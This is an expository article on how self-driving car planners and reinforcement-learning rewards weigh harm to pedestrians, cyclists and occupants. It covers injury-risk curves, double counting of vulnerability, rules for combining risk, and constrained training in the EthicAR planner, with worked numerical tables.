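The coefficients come from separate fits to US crash records, one for people in vehicles and one for pedestrians and cyclists. The term c_area adjusts for which side of the vehicle takes the impact. The model leaves out age, gender and other personal characteristics. Li and Okhrin adopted the same equations, so the two planners share any errors in them.

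Harm to a road user, h, is the probability that their worst injury reaches at least level 3 ("serious") on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors use to grade injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (unsurvivable). Researchers call this outcome MAIS3+, and it covers very different injuries. *A Generic Trauma Severity Computer Method Applied to Pedestrian Collisions* (2020) lists a risk of death of 0.8 to 2.1 per cent at level 3 and more than 50 per cent at level 5. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, but counting every injury from level 3 upwards equally in effect treats death as no worse than a survivable serious injury.

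### How the injury curves separate people

*HABIT* (2025), a benchmark that tests driving software around simulated pedestrians, uses a published curve of the same shape. The probability of a serious injury to a pedestrian is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3.164 − 0.288v)), where v is the impact speed in metres per second. At 10 m/s, the probability is 43 per cent.

The occupants of the car that meets the truck undergo nearly the same velocity change as the pedestrian, 9.1 m/s. Evans and colleagues cite research that puts the probability of serious injury in a frontal car crash at 10 per cent for a velocity change of 7.78 m/s. The occupants' probability is therefore somewhat above 10 per cent, far below the pedestrian's 43 per cent. The two figures come from different studies, so the gap between them is approximate.

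The occupants of the car that hits the pedestrian are in almost no danger. A formula in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) estimates the probability of a death in a two-vehicle crash as (Δv ÷ 31.74)⁴. It gives about 0.7 per cent for the car that collides with the truck, and would give about one in 20 million at the 0.48 m/s from the pedestrian crash.

Applying moral weights requires a separate h for each person, on the same scale. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) combines two vehicles' injury curves into the probability that someone in at least one of them is hurt. If each has a probability of 0.1, the combined figure is 0.19, which no longer shows who bears the risk. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) treats the parties separately, but uses impact speed for the pedestrian and the crushing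 of the car's front for its occupants. To compare the two, someone would have to decide how many centimetres of crushing equal a given chance of injuring a pedestrian, and that conversion could easily contain an unstated moral weight.

### A simpler harm score

de Moura, Chatila and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*, multiply the velocity change by a vulnerability constant:

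h = vulnerability constant × Δv

They also use the conservation of momentum, but they simplify crashes with pedestrians by assuming that the pedestrian takes on the car's full velocity, the car doesn't slow down, and its occupants suffer no harm. In their simulation, the speeds were too low for the fatality curves to distinguish between road users, so they set the constant to 1 for everyone. A pedestrian and a car occupant with the same velocity change therefore received the same harm score.

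Evans and colleagues later calculated the constant as 1 ÷ (1 − P), where P is the probability of a serious injury. It is 1.11 when P is 10 per cent and 2 when P is 50 per cent. Oddly, when a pedestrian and a car occupant are equally likely to suffer a severe injury, the occupant gets the higher harm score despite being shielded by the car. On their figures, a pedestrian reaches a 10 per cent probability of severe injury at 6.94 m/s, and a car occupant in a frontal crash reaches it at 7.78 m/s. Multiplying each speed by 1.11 gives a harm score of 7.7 for the pedestrian and 8.6 for the occupant.

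Their worked example gives a pedestrian and the car's occupants almost the same harm score. A pedestrian hit at 14.1 m/s scores 15.71, while the occupants score 15.80 if the car hits a wall at 14.2 m/s. The curve in *HABIT* would give that pedestrian a 71 per cent probability of serious injury. With this harm score, equal weights protect pedestrians mainly because they are light, not because they lack a car body.

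Evans and colleagues also use the velocity changes at which the risk reaches 10 per cent as thresholds. These are 6.94 m/s for pedestrians and, for car crashes, 7.78 m/s for frontal impacts, 10.56 m/s for rear impacts, 5.56 m/s for impacts on the driver's side and 6.39 m/s for impacts on the other side. The software classes the risk as severe above the threshold, so near a threshold an error of a few tenths of a metre per second could change whom the car protects.

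### Problems with the data

The thresholds are less precise than they look. The pedestrian threshold uses a stricter definition of severe injury than the car thresholds. Under that definition, the squared grades of the three worst-injured body regions must add up to more than 9. A single level 3 injury scores exactly 9, so it doesn't count for a pedestrian, although it would for a car occupant. If the same definition applied to both, the pedestrian threshold would be lower and the gap wider.

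Other sources give different values. The curve in *HABIT* reaches 10 per cent at about 3.4 m/s, half the pedestrian threshold that Evans and colleagues use. Autoliv, a maker of car safety equipment, gives the same pedestrian figure as they do, 25 km/h (6.9 m/s), but puts the safe speed for cars in head-on crashes at 55 km/h. If two equal cars collide head-on at that speed, each undergoes a velocity change of 15.3 m/s, nearly twice the 7.78 m/s threshold that Evans and colleagues use for cars. The car body therefore raises the tolerable velocity change by a factor of 1.1 or 2.2, depending on the source. The choice of source could affect a car's behaviour as much as many moral weights would.

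The Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025) confirms that most studies use the 10 per cent threshold. It recommends a maximum of 10 mph, or 4.5 m/s, where there are many pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists.

The car thresholds also come only from belted front-seat occupants aged 16 to 55, so they provide little information about the risk to a child in the back or an 80-year-old passenger. Evans and colleagues add that the pedestrian data come from a few countries, that investigators often have to estimate the impact speed, and that some crashes go unreported. If the unreported crashes are mostly minor, the data make a given speed look more dangerous than it is.

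Velocity change doesn't account for the shape of the striking vehicle. An 80 kg cyclist's velocity changes by 95 per cent of the relative speed in a crash with the 1,600 kg car and by 99.5 per cent with the 16,000 kg truck, so the model predicts almost the same harm. But *Injury and fatality risks for child pedestrians and cyclists on public roads* found that injured cyclists under 20 were about eight times as likely to die when hit by a truck or bus as when hit by a car. Differences in speed and location may explain some of this gap.

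Adding age to the model could make the car less careful around children. In the same data, injured pedestrians under 10 were about half as likely to die as those in their twenties, which may be because cars hit small children on slower streets. A model that applied this ratio directly would halve the estimated harm to a child.

Another problem is that h is often assigned to a vehicle rather than a person. Geisslinger first found that impacts on the driver's side caused more harm, only because that seat is always occupied, and corrected this by treating both sides alike. The car still has no count of the people in another vehicle. If a full bus and a pedestrian each enter the reward as one road user with a weight of 1, each bus passenger counts for only a fraction as much as the pedestrian.

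Fitted curves can also be wrong at the extremes. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) uses a US curve for minor injuries that conflicts with the curves for worse injuries when Δv exceeds 85 km/h. A logistic curve also never reaches zero, and the one in *HABIT* gives a pedestrian a 4 per cent probability of serious injury at an impact speed of zero. This flaw matters at walking pace. On the *HABIT* curve, slowing from 2 m/s to 1 m/s lowers h only from 0.070 to 0.053, so a car in a car park would gain little reward for slowing down near a pedestrian. Geisslinger considers the flaw unimportant in his own model, since two stationary objects can't collide.

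### Extra weights and double counting

When the harm model correctly uses separate injury curves for pedestrians and vehicle occupants, equal moral weights already make the car protect pedestrians more. Suppose the car can move away from a pedestrian only by moving closer to an oncoming truck. Hitting the pedestrian would cause them a harm of 0.43, while hitting the truck would cause the car's passenger a harm of 0.14 and leave the truck driver unhurt. With both weights at 1, the car accepts an increase of up to three percentage points in the probability of hitting the truck for each point it cuts from the probability of hitting the pedestrian.

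Suppose the designer gives pedestrians a weight of 3 because they are three times as easily hurt. The car then accepts up to nine percentage points instead of three, because the pedestrian's fragility is counted twice, once in h and once in w.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested a planner with no extra weight for vulnerable road users in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Compared with a planner that minimised only the self-driving car's own risk, their planner lowered the highest risks to vulnerable road users by more than it raised the highest risks to the car. This was partly due to the harm model and partly due to the cost function, which also favours equal risks. Vulnerable road users still bore more risk than the car because they would suffer worse injuries. In the few crashes, the total harm to vulnerable road users was about the same with both planners.

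It is easy to count a road user's vulnerability twice by accident. Li and Okhrin's harm model already reflects the greater vulnerability of pedestrians and cyclists, yet their driving reward also has a larger penalty for hitting one of them than for hitting a vehicle. That larger penalty needs a justification other than vulnerability, as do the additional weights for vulnerable road users that they suggest for future versions.

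It can be reasonable to use the same fact twice. Geisslinger and colleagues propose a small discount, based on vehicle mass, on the risk to motorised road users. A discount of 0.1 works like a moral weight of 0.9. Mass already lowers a truck driver's h, because a heavy vehicle's velocity changes less in a crash. But the discount is justified separately by the greater danger that heavy vehicles bring to the road, so its size should depend on that danger and not on how well the truck protects its driver. The 2,000 scenarios didn't test this discount.

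A designer can check for double counting by supposing that a cyclist and a van driver would each suffer the same harm, say 0.2. If the cyclist should still count for more, perhaps because the van brings the danger, the extra weight expresses a further moral claim. If there is no longer a reason for the extra weight, the reason was probably the cyclist's vulnerability, which the harm number already includes.

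Designers can also check what a weight is for by asking whether they would change it if the harm model improved. Suppose better data doubled the estimate of h for cyclists hit by trucks. A designer who would then lower the cyclist's weight had been using it to correct the harm model. The correction may be sensible, but it belongs in h, because other people can check a harm estimate against crash records and can't check a moral claim that way.

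A designer who wants everyone to end up equally safe can justify a higher weight for pedestrians because they are vulnerable, but this reason disappears when the harms are equal. The aim also limits how high the weight can be. In the earlier example of the narrow road, any pedestrian weight between about 1.29 and 1.67 makes the car swing out halfway, which gives the pedestrian and the passenger the same risk. A weight of 2 makes the car swing out fully, and the passenger then bears seven times the pedestrian's risk. The designer would need a reason other than equal safety to justify that weight.

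## Where in the reward can the weights go?

Once the software has a collision probability and a harm for each person, the designer must decide where the moral weights enter the reward. The basic formula applies them to risk. Published planners also favour some people through the penalty for a crash, the rule that combines everyone's risks, a limit on total risk, or an order of priority.

The effect of a weight depends on where it appears in the reward. In the basic formula, a pedestrian weight of 2 makes the car count each unit of risk to the pedestrian as much as two units of risk to the passenger. In a rule that equalises risk, the same weight makes the car aim for a pedestrian risk half as high as the passenger's.

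### Different penalties for different victims

The simplest place is the crash penalty. The reward falls by a fixed amount, c, when the car hits someone, and c depends on the type of road user:

reward = progress + comfort − c(type of road user hit)

This needs no model of p or h, because the simulator records what the car hit. The car crashes during training, and the policy gradually learns which situations lead to crashes. The ratio between two penalties works only roughly like a ratio of moral weights, because a crash usually ends the training episode and the car also loses the reward it would have earned later. That loss is the same whoever the car hits, so it brings the ratio between the total losses closer to one.

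A policy that already drives well rarely crashes, so it has few crashes to learn from. If cyclists appear in one training scenario in fifty, the policy may hit almost none of them late in training, and a larger penalty doesn't give it more collisions to learn from. A fixed penalty also gives the car no reason to brake when it is certain to hit somebody.

Grading the penalty by harm solves the braking problem. In *Ethical Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Vakili and colleagues (2025) take this approach with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the total future reward for each action the car could take. The car takes the action with the highest estimate. Vakili and colleagues criticise earlier learning systems for relying on rewards that emphasise technical measures such as comfort.

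If a designer sets a penalty of 5 for a slight injury, 20 for a serious one and 100 for a death, braking enough to turn a death into a serious injury reduces the penalty by 80. Braking that leaves the injury in the same grade doesn't reduce it at all. A deep Q-network also chooses from a fixed list of actions, so the weights can't make the car swerve gently if the list has no gentle swerve.

### Weights on risk

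Weights on continuous risk, as in the basic formula, affect the reward even when there is no collision. A car that passes a cyclist with a 1 per cent chance of a collision loses some reward every time, including the 99 times out of 100 when it doesn't hit the cyclist. The policy can therefore learn about cyclists from ordinary driving.

The disadvantage is that errors in the risk model become errors in the policy. If the model assigns a collision probability of zero to a pedestrian one metre from the car, the car can learn to pass that close at full speed. A crash penalty would eventually correct this, because the simulator detects crashes regardless of what the model predicted. The two placements therefore complement each other, but a designer who puts unequal weights in both has to work out their combined effect.

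MindBlog (2025) reproduces the abstract of a study that weights risks by category of road user. The scheme first assesses the risk that each road user poses to the car, then applies the category weights and merges the results into a single "behavioral belief" that guides the decision. The test used 2,000 simulated scenarios. According to OODA Loop's *Autonomous cars with 'social sensitivity' cut threat to road users, study finds*, cyclists, pedestrians and motorcyclists gained the most protection. One would expect this result from category weights, but the merging step could also have contributed.

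### Average, inequality and worst case

A weighted sum is one way to combine risks to different people. Geisslinger and colleagues use three others, which they call the Bayes, equality and maximin principles:

- Average risk: add up everyone's risk and divide by the number of people.
- Inequality: take the difference in risk between every pair of people and average those differences.
- Worst case: take the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, ignoring its probability, and raise it to a power γ of at least 1.

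In the earlier narrow-road example, the car can pass close to the pedestrian or swing out halfway. Suppose it can also brake hard and then pass close. Braking halves the harm a collision would do to the pedestrian, but the vehicle behind might hit the car.

| Manoeuvre | Risk to pedestrian | Risk to passenger | Average risk | Difference in risk | Greatest possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
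| Pass close | 0.0100 | 0.0020 | 0.0060 | 0.0080 | 0.40 |
| Swing out halfway | 0.0065 | 0.0065 | 0.0065 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Brake hard, then pass close | 0.0050 | 0.0120 | 0.0085 | 0.0070 | 0.20 |

A car that minimises the average passes close, one that minimises inequality swings out halfway, and one that minimises the worst case brakes. Swinging out doesn't improve the worst case, because it makes hitting the pedestrian less likely but, at the same speed, no less harmful. A worst-case rule therefore mostly affects speed.

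A pedestrian weight of 2 changes the first two choices. Under the average rule, the weighted averages become 0.011, 0.00975 and 0.011, so the car swings out halfway. Under the inequality rule, the weighted differences become 0.018, 0.0065 and 0.002, so the car brakes. The inequality rule no longer favors equal risks, because the weighted difference is zero only when the pedestrian's risk is half the passenger's.

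A planner can also add the three rules together, and the exponent γ, which can look like a technical setting, then determines who bears the risk. Most risks are far below 0.1 because collisions are unlikely, but the worst-case term leaves out probability and can easily reach 0.4. With equal weights on the three rules and a γ of 5, the worst-case term is still large enough to make the car brake. With a γ of 6, the car swings out halfway.

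Dividing by the number of people also makes one person's risk count for less in a busier scene. If one cyclist faces a risk of 0.01 and nobody else faces any, the average is 0.005 in a scene with two people and 0.0005 in a scene with twenty. Geisslinger and colleagues divide so that the size of the risk term doesn't depend on how many road users are present. But the progress and comfort terms don't get smaller as people are added, so the cyclist's risk counts for a tenth as much relative to them in the scene with twenty.

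### One crash under three rules

de Moura and colleagues compared combining rules in a simulated crash. Two pedestrians step into the road in front of a self-driving car that can't stop in time. It moves into the opposite lane, where another vehicle suddenly appears directly ahead, and every remaining option leads to a collision. The planner doesn't learn, and it applies an ethical rule only when it can't find a safe option.

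The utilitarian rule minimises the sum of everyone's expected harm. The contractarian rule draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities should benefit the worst off. It starts from the action with the smallest spread of harms, measured by the standard deviation. It then reduces the greatest harm as far as possible without making anyone else worse off than under that action. The egalitarian rule multiplies harms by their variance, so a large total and a large spread both count against an action.

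All three rules led the car to steer sharply away from the other vehicle and hit a pedestrian, but with different use of the accelerator and brakes:

| Rule | Choice of speed | Harm to ego vehicle | Harm to pedestrian 1 | Harm to pedestrian 2 | Harm to other vehicle | Score under the rule | Final impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Brake | 0.364 | 3.90 | 0 | 0.694 | 4.96 (sum) | 3.1 m/s |
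| Contractarian | Hold speed | 0.383 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 0.730 | 1.83 (standard deviation) | 4.0 m/s |
| Egalitarian | Accelerate | 0.431 | 4.91 | 4.60 | 0.824 | 46.05 (weighted by variance) | 4.5 m/s |

These scores use the simple harm scale based on velocity change and are not probabilities of injury. The egalitarian rule produced the highest harm for every party. The car accelerated into a situation in which it was predicted to hit both pedestrians, which made their harms more alike. De Moura and colleagues accept that this rule did worse than the other two here and suggest that a measure of spread other than variance might work better.

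The harm estimates changed from run to run along with the rule, which weakens the simulation as evidence about combining rules. For braking with the same sharp steering, the expected harm to the first pedestrian was 0 in the contractarian run, 3.90 in the utilitarian run and 3.34 in the egalitarian run. The expected harm to the other vehicle was 6.94, 0.694 and 7.20, respectively. The utilitarian rule would also have held speed if applied to the harms listed for the contractarian run, and the contractarian rule would also have braked if applied to those for the utilitarian run.

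The planner may have produced these differences by looking ahead. It counts the expected harm of a later crash as part of the harm of the action that leads to it, so an action's harm can depend on what the same rule would choose a moment later. If so, the rules did cause the different manoeuvres, but through later choices that the tables don't show.

The egalitarian result has another problem. The published scores favour accelerating (46.05) over holding speed (50.00), although accelerating had a total harm of 10.8 in that run and holding speed had 5.8. If the rule multiplies each total by the variance of the four listed harms, accelerating scores about 46 but holding speed scores only about 21, so the car should have held speed. The invented narrow-road example shows more clearly that the combining rule matters, because every rule there starts from the same risks.

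### Geisslinger's planner

Geisslinger and colleagues combine the average, inequality and worst-case rules in one cost function and give each a weight. The weights apply to these principles rather than to types of road user, but raising the weight on equality still benefits pedestrians in the many scenes where they bear the greater risk.

A fourth principle, responsibility, does apply to individuals. The planner assigns each road user a number r, at least 0 and less than 1, and subtracts that share of their risk from the average term. An r of 0.3 works like a moral weight of 0.7. A road user can become responsible by breaking a traffic rule. The planner calculates the area each person could physically reach without breaking traffic rules, and if it predicts a collision outside that area, the person may be responsible for it. Geisslinger and colleagues leave open how large r should be for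 a given violation.

The discount is meant to ensure that the car never gains from increasing a responsible person's risk. This works only if the discount is divided by the number of road users, as the average is, but the printed formula omits that division. With ten people in the scene and any r above 0.1, the formula as printed would lower the cost when that person's risk rose. It should be corrected before being used in a reward function for a learning car, because training tends to produce behavior that exploits such loopholes.

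Tolksdorf and colleagues report a published objection that this planner takes some of its principles out of context and that these principles may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios. The average and equality principles can do so. Suppose a car passes a cyclist, with a risk of 0.010 for the cyclist and 0.002 for the car's passenger. Drifting towards oncoming traffic would raise the passenger's risk to 0.006 without helping the cyclist. The average risk would rise from 0.006 to 0.008, but the difference between the two risks would fall from 0.008 to 0.004. With equal weights on the two principles, the combined cost would fall from 0.014 to 0.012, so the car would prefer to drift.

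Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. It applies to this cost function whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on the average, regardless of the number of people, so a designer can avoid it by keeping the equality weight below that threshold. A weighted sum is meant to settle conflicts between principles, so such conflicts aren't a flaw in themselves, but the weights must rule out results that no one would defend.

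Geisslinger and colleagues also set a maximum acceptable risk. The planner sorts candidate paths into four levels of validity and always chooses from the highest level available. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the maximum and staying behind would not, the car stays behind, however much time it loses. When no fully valid path exists, the planner ignores comfort and progress and minimises only the risk cost. The maximum can't be zero, because all driving involves some risk, so the car would never move.

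### Strict priority

The validity levels put a safety limit ahead of convenience. A designer can also rank people in this way. The planner first minimises the risk to the highest-ranked person, then minimises the risk to the next person only among plans that are equally good for the first. Li and Okhrin describe an earlier optimising planner, by Wang and colleagues, that reduces collision risks in descending order of such a ranking.

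Strict priority needs no numerical weights, so it suits a designer who can defend a ranking but not a ratio. But it accepts any increase in risk to a lower-ranked person in exchange for any reduction, however small, in risk to a higher-ranked one. On the narrow road, swinging out fully gives the pedestrian a risk of 0.002 and the passenger 0.014. If swinging out even further would lower the pedestrian's risk to 0.0019 and raise the passenger's to 0.050, a car that puts the pedestrian first would have to do it. A weighted sum would lead to the same choice only if the pedestrian's weight were more than 360 times the passenger's.

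The usual remedy is a tolerance. If the planner treats pedestrian risks within 0.001 of the minimum as equal, the car accepts a pedestrian risk of 0.002 and spares the passenger. But the tolerance then acts much like a weight, and somebody has to justify its size. Without a tolerance, the people lower in the ranking have almost no influence, because estimates with many decimal places are hardly ever exactly tied.

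A weighted reward can approximate a priority order if the weights are far enough apart. De Moura and colleagues make the penalties for getting too close to other road users about ten times larger than those for breaking traffic rules, so that the car won't risk a collision to obey a rule. This works until enough penalties for breaking rules add up to one for getting too close.

A rule about conduct can also take priority over reducing harm to anyone. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) train learning planners under two moral frameworks in scenarios where a collision is imminent. The utilitarian version minimises total casualties, and the Kantian version makes the car stay on course. Moral weights have no role in the Kantian version because the car doesn't compare the victims.

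Learning systems seem to handle ordered rules poorly. Suder, Williams and colleagues built MoralityGym, a set of 98 problems modelled on trolley dilemmas, in which moral norms form an ordered chain of constraints. MoralityGym scores moral behaviour separately from success at the task. Standard safe reinforcement learning methods, which train a policy to respect limits, had key limitations on these problems. The problems are not driving scenarios, so the results are weak evidence of how well such methods would handle a ranking of road users in traffic.

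### A limit with a growing multiplier

Safe reinforcement learning keeps the ordinary reward and the risk cost apart. The policy maximises its expected total reward, J, while its expected total cost, D, must stay at or below a limit, η. A common way to train it is to combine the two with a multiplier, λ:

J − λ × (D − η)

Training adjusts the policy to make this expression as large as possible. Meanwhile, to enforce the limit the designer has set, the training software adjusts the penalty λ, raising it whenever D is above the limit and lowering it, though never below zero, whenever D is under the limit.

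Suppose a car can overtake a cyclist for a reward of 1 and a risk cost of 0.8, or wait for a reward of 0 and a risk cost of 0.1. The limit on the average cost is 0.6. With λ at 0, the car always overtakes. Its cost of 0.8 exceeds the limit, so λ grows to about 1.43, where overtaking and waiting score the same. Above that value the car always waits, its cost falls to 0.1, and λ shrinks again. Training can settle on a policy that overtakes about 71 per cent of the time, which brings the average cost to exactly 0.6.

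As the example shows, such a constraint limits an average, so the car can still take the dangerous option fairly often. It also doesn't reward the car for being safer than required, because the multiplier falls towards zero once the average is well below the limit. A fixed penalty on risk rewards further reductions at any level of risk.

The multiplier λ scales the entire risk cost, so it also leaves the relative weights within that cost unchanged. A pedestrian weight of 2 stays twice a passenger weight of 1, however large λ becomes. A designer could instead set one limit for the risk to pedestrians and another for the risk to passengers. Training would then produce a multiplier for each limit, and the ratio between the two would act as the moral weight. This could suit a regulator who finds it easier to state a tolerable risk for each group than a relative weight between them.

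### EthicAR

Li and Okhrin used a constraint of this kind in EthicAR, the learning planner discussed earlier. Its policy, which has a memory of recent moments, chooses a target speed, a sideways position and a planning time of up to two seconds every tenth of a second. Conventional controllers then work out a smooth path and follow it.

Li and Okhrin trained the policies in a simulator on 1,300 traffic scenarios that the self-driving car company Waymo had recorded in US cities, and tested them on 75 others. In ethical mode, the risk cost combines the average, inequality and worst-case rules, each with a weight of 3.33. In selfish mode, it contains only the risk to the ego vehicle, with a weight of 10. Standard mode has no risk cost, only the ordinary driving reward with its crash penalties.

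They also trained versions that subtract the risk cost directly from the reward instead of limiting it. The table compares the average risks in the test scenarios:

| Training | Cost limit | Risk to others | Risk to ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| EthicAR, ethical mode | 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.029 |
| EthicAR, ethical mode | 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.031 |
| EthicAR, ethical mode | 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.031 |
| EthicAR, selfish mode | 0.6 | 0.099 | 0.041 |
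| EthicAR, selfish mode | 0.75 | 0.157 | 0.044 |
| EthicAR, selfish mode | 1.0 | 0.119 | 0.025 |
| Ethical cost subtracted from reward | None | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Selfish cost subtracted from reward | None | 0.164 | 0.040 |
| Standard mode | None | 0.398 | 0.082 |

At the strictest limit, ethical mode cut the risk to others by 82 per cent compared with standard mode. Selfish mode cut it by 75 per cent, even though it doesn't count other people's risk. Most of the improvement therefore came from penalising risk of some kind. This makes sense because a collision is equally likely for both parties, so avoiding it protects both. Li and Okhrin add that a car protecting itself chooses smoother and safer paths.

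The remaining gap between 0.099 and 0.071 is harder to interpret. The results varied widely, with a spread of about 0.07 around each average. The same limit of 0.6 applies to two different cost functions, so it may have been stricter in ethical mode.

Li and Okhrin highlight that ethical mode also lowered the ego vehicle's own risk, and they suggest that considerate driving benefits everyone. Ego risk was lower in ethical mode at limits of 0.6 and 0.75, but at 1.0 it was higher, at 0.031 against 0.025 in selfish mode. They also trained two simplified versions of EthicAR, one without the memory and one without the extra replay of dangerous moments. Across all ten pairs of ethical and selfish policies, the ethical policy had lower ego risk in only four and lower risk to others in five. Li and Okhrin attribute the poor results of the simplified versions to ineffective training. If they are right,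 an ethical cost function helps little unless the training method can learn from it.

Limiting the risk cost also reduced risk to others more than subtracting it did. In the ethical versions, that risk was 0.071 with the limit and 0.158 with subtraction. But the effect of a fixed penalty depends on its size, and a larger one might have removed much of the difference. The advantage of the multiplier may be that it finds a suitable size automatically.

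In one scenario, the car followed a cyclist on a two-lane road with heavy oncoming traffic. The standard policy and both simplified versions of EthicAR tried to overtake through a narrow gap. The full version, in ethical mode, stayed behind the cyclist and kept the risk to others at or below 0.1. In another scenario, a vehicle without right of way turned right into the car's path. The standard policy crashed into it, while EthicAR let it merge.

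EthicAR protected the cyclist without giving cyclists any extra moral weight. Its risk cost counts everyone equally, and it treats cyclists differently only in its crash penalties, which are 15 for a cyclist and 10 for a vehicle. The published averages combine drivers, pedestrians and cyclists into one group of "others", so they can't show whether one of these groups benefited more than the other two.

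These figures come from an earlier version of the paper. The latest revision, from November 2025, is retitled *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (Li and Okhrin, 2025). Its new main result is 25 to 45 per cent fewer conflicts at matched rates of task success, with comfort measures within 5 per cent. The result covers two benchmarks and five training runs with different random starting points, which makes it more convincing than a result from a single benchmark. However, a count of conflicts doesn't measure how the car divided risk between people.

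Li and Okhrin propose multiplying the risk and harm terms of vulnerable road users by extra weights. They expect this to be a simple adjustment, but they did not test it. Doubling the weight for cyclists raises the total cost whenever a cyclist is at risk, so an unchanged limit of 0.6 becomes stricter and the car has to drive more cautiously overall. Cyclists would probably be safer, but some of the gain would come from the stricter limit and not from their higher weight relative to other road users. A fair test would therefore compare the weighted policy with an unweighted one that is equally cautious overall.

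## How should the weights change as the car approaches different road users?

Evans and colleagues (2023) propose a rule for changing the weights during a journey. If the car is approaching someone whose claim is stronger than its passengers', that person's weight should rise, so that slowing down or keeping more distance earns a higher reward than carrying on. The weight should fall if the passengers' claim is stronger. Because the rule compares claims, the same cyclist could have a high weight in front of a taxi and a low one in front of a school bus.

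The rule modifies the reward in the planner that de Moura and colleagues built, which makes no distinction between road users. There, every collision costs the same, and so does getting close to anyone. Evans and colleagues multiply both costs by a weight for the road user concerned:

- No collision: reward = performance + traffic rules + Σᵢ (wᵢ × proximity costᵢ)
- Collision with person i: reward = wᵢ × collision cost

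The costs are negative, so a higher weight lowers the reward. Evans and colleagues present the rule as a design and did not simulate it. No one else appears to have published a test of it.

Their description is also ambiguous. They want the weight to increase as the car approaches someone with a stronger claim, but they also write that it "does not change with time or with any other property" except the valences. They may mean that each road user has a constant weight, and the increase happens when the car leaves a truck behind and approaches a cyclist, or that the cyclist's own weight increases as the car gets closer. The equations fit constant weights better. In that case, the rule is just the basic formula with a different w for each person.

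Evans and colleagues allow the weight to be a set of constants, a polynomial or any other function. They suggest fitting it to specially chosen dilemmas before fitting the rest of the reward, so that later tuning for comfort or speed doesn't cancel the ethical settings.

### An illustrative formula

For a weight that climbs or drops with the gap, the designer needs a formula. Let kᵢ be the claim of road user i divided by the claim of the people in the car. The obvious idea is to multiply kᵢ by a measure of nearness, but then everyone far away has a weight close to zero, and the weight rises towards everybody, including people with weak claims. The following version starts everyone at 1 and moves the weight towards kᵢ:

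wᵢ = 1 + aᵢ × (kᵢ − 1), with a floor of 0.5

The approach factor, aᵢ, is 3 seconds divided by the time to collision, which is the time the car would take to reach the person at its present closing speed. It can't exceed 1, and it is 0 when the gap is not shrinking.

All the numbers in the next table are invented. Car passengers have a claim of 1, a pedestrian 2 and a cyclist 1.5. A truck driver has a claim of 0.8 because a truck brings more danger to the road than a car does. The school bus is also self-driving, and its designer gives the children on board a claim of 2 because they did not choose the trip. The closing speed is always 10 m/s.

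| Ego vehicle | Approaching | Claim ratio k | Weight at 90 m | Weight at 60 m | Weight at 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Pedestrian | 2 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Car | Cyclist | 1.5 | 1.17 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| Car | Truck driver | 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| School bus | Pedestrian | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| School bus | Cyclist | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| School bus | Truck driver | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 (floor) |

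The pedestrian has twice as much weight in front of the car as in front of the bus. Whether that is right depends on the children's claim of 2, which is disputable. A bus is heavy and dangerous to others, which counts against a higher claim for the people inside, by the same reasoning applied to the truck driver. The number of children doesn't justify a higher claim either, because the reward already has a separate risk term for each child.

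The floor stops a weight from getting so low that the car would take almost any risk with a person to save a little time. The published reward function in *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* has no floor. Its weight on safety is zero unless a pedestrian is on the road straight ahead, a pedestrian is on a crossing, or another vehicle is blocking the view of a crossing. A person walking along one side of a road with no crossing meets none of these conditions, so the car loses no reward for driving past them at speed.

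In a life-threatening emergency, German law does not allow the car to give people outside it less weight than its passengers, so the minimum weight would have to rise to 1. The school bus would then give the cyclist and the truck driver the same weight as its own passengers, and the rule could only raise weights above 1.

### Claim, risk, and safety against progress

A car can become more careful near a pedestrian because the pedestrian's weight has increased, the estimated risk has increased, or all risk now has more weight relative to progress. These changes can lead to different behaviour.

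On the narrow road described earlier, passing close gave the pedestrian a risk of 0.010 and the passenger a risk of 0.002, while swinging out gave the pedestrian 0.002 and the passenger 0.014. Suppose the car can also stay behind the pedestrian, which adds no risk but loses progress worth 0.020. The table shows the total penalty for each option.

| What changes | Pass close | Swing out | Stay behind | Car's choice |
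|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.020 | Pass close |
| Pedestrian's weight doubles | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.020 | Swing out |
| Pedestrian's risk doubles | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.020 | Swing out |
| Weight on all risk doubles | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.020 | Stay behind |

Doubling the weight on the pedestrian's risk protects the pedestrian but exposes the passenger to more risk, while doubling the weight on all risk only lengthens the passenger's trip. A designer who wants the car to be gentler near schools may therefore do better to raise the weight on all risk there, without having to decide whose claim is stronger.

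That approach has a limit. Abouelazm and colleagues warn that if progress has the lowest weight in the reward, the car may learn never to move. The multiplier in constrained training also scales all risk at once, but it changes during training, not from scene to scene.

Doubling the pedestrian's weight gives the same total as doubling their risk, so an observer who sees only the car's choices can't tell which one the designer changed.

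### Whether a change in risk is enough

Risk rises as the car gets closer even if the weight stays the same, so the weight may not need to change too. One way to check is to compare a pedestrian weight fixed at 2 with one that rises from 1 to 2 under the illustrative formula. Suppose slowing from 10 m/s to 5 m/s halves the risk to the pedestrian.

| Distance | Risk before and after slowing | Gain from slowing, weight fixed at 2 | Gain from slowing, rising weight |
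|---|---|---|---|
| 90 m | 0.0002, 0.0001 | 0.00020 | 0.00015 |
| 30 m | 0.0040, 0.0020 | 0.0040 | 0.0050 |

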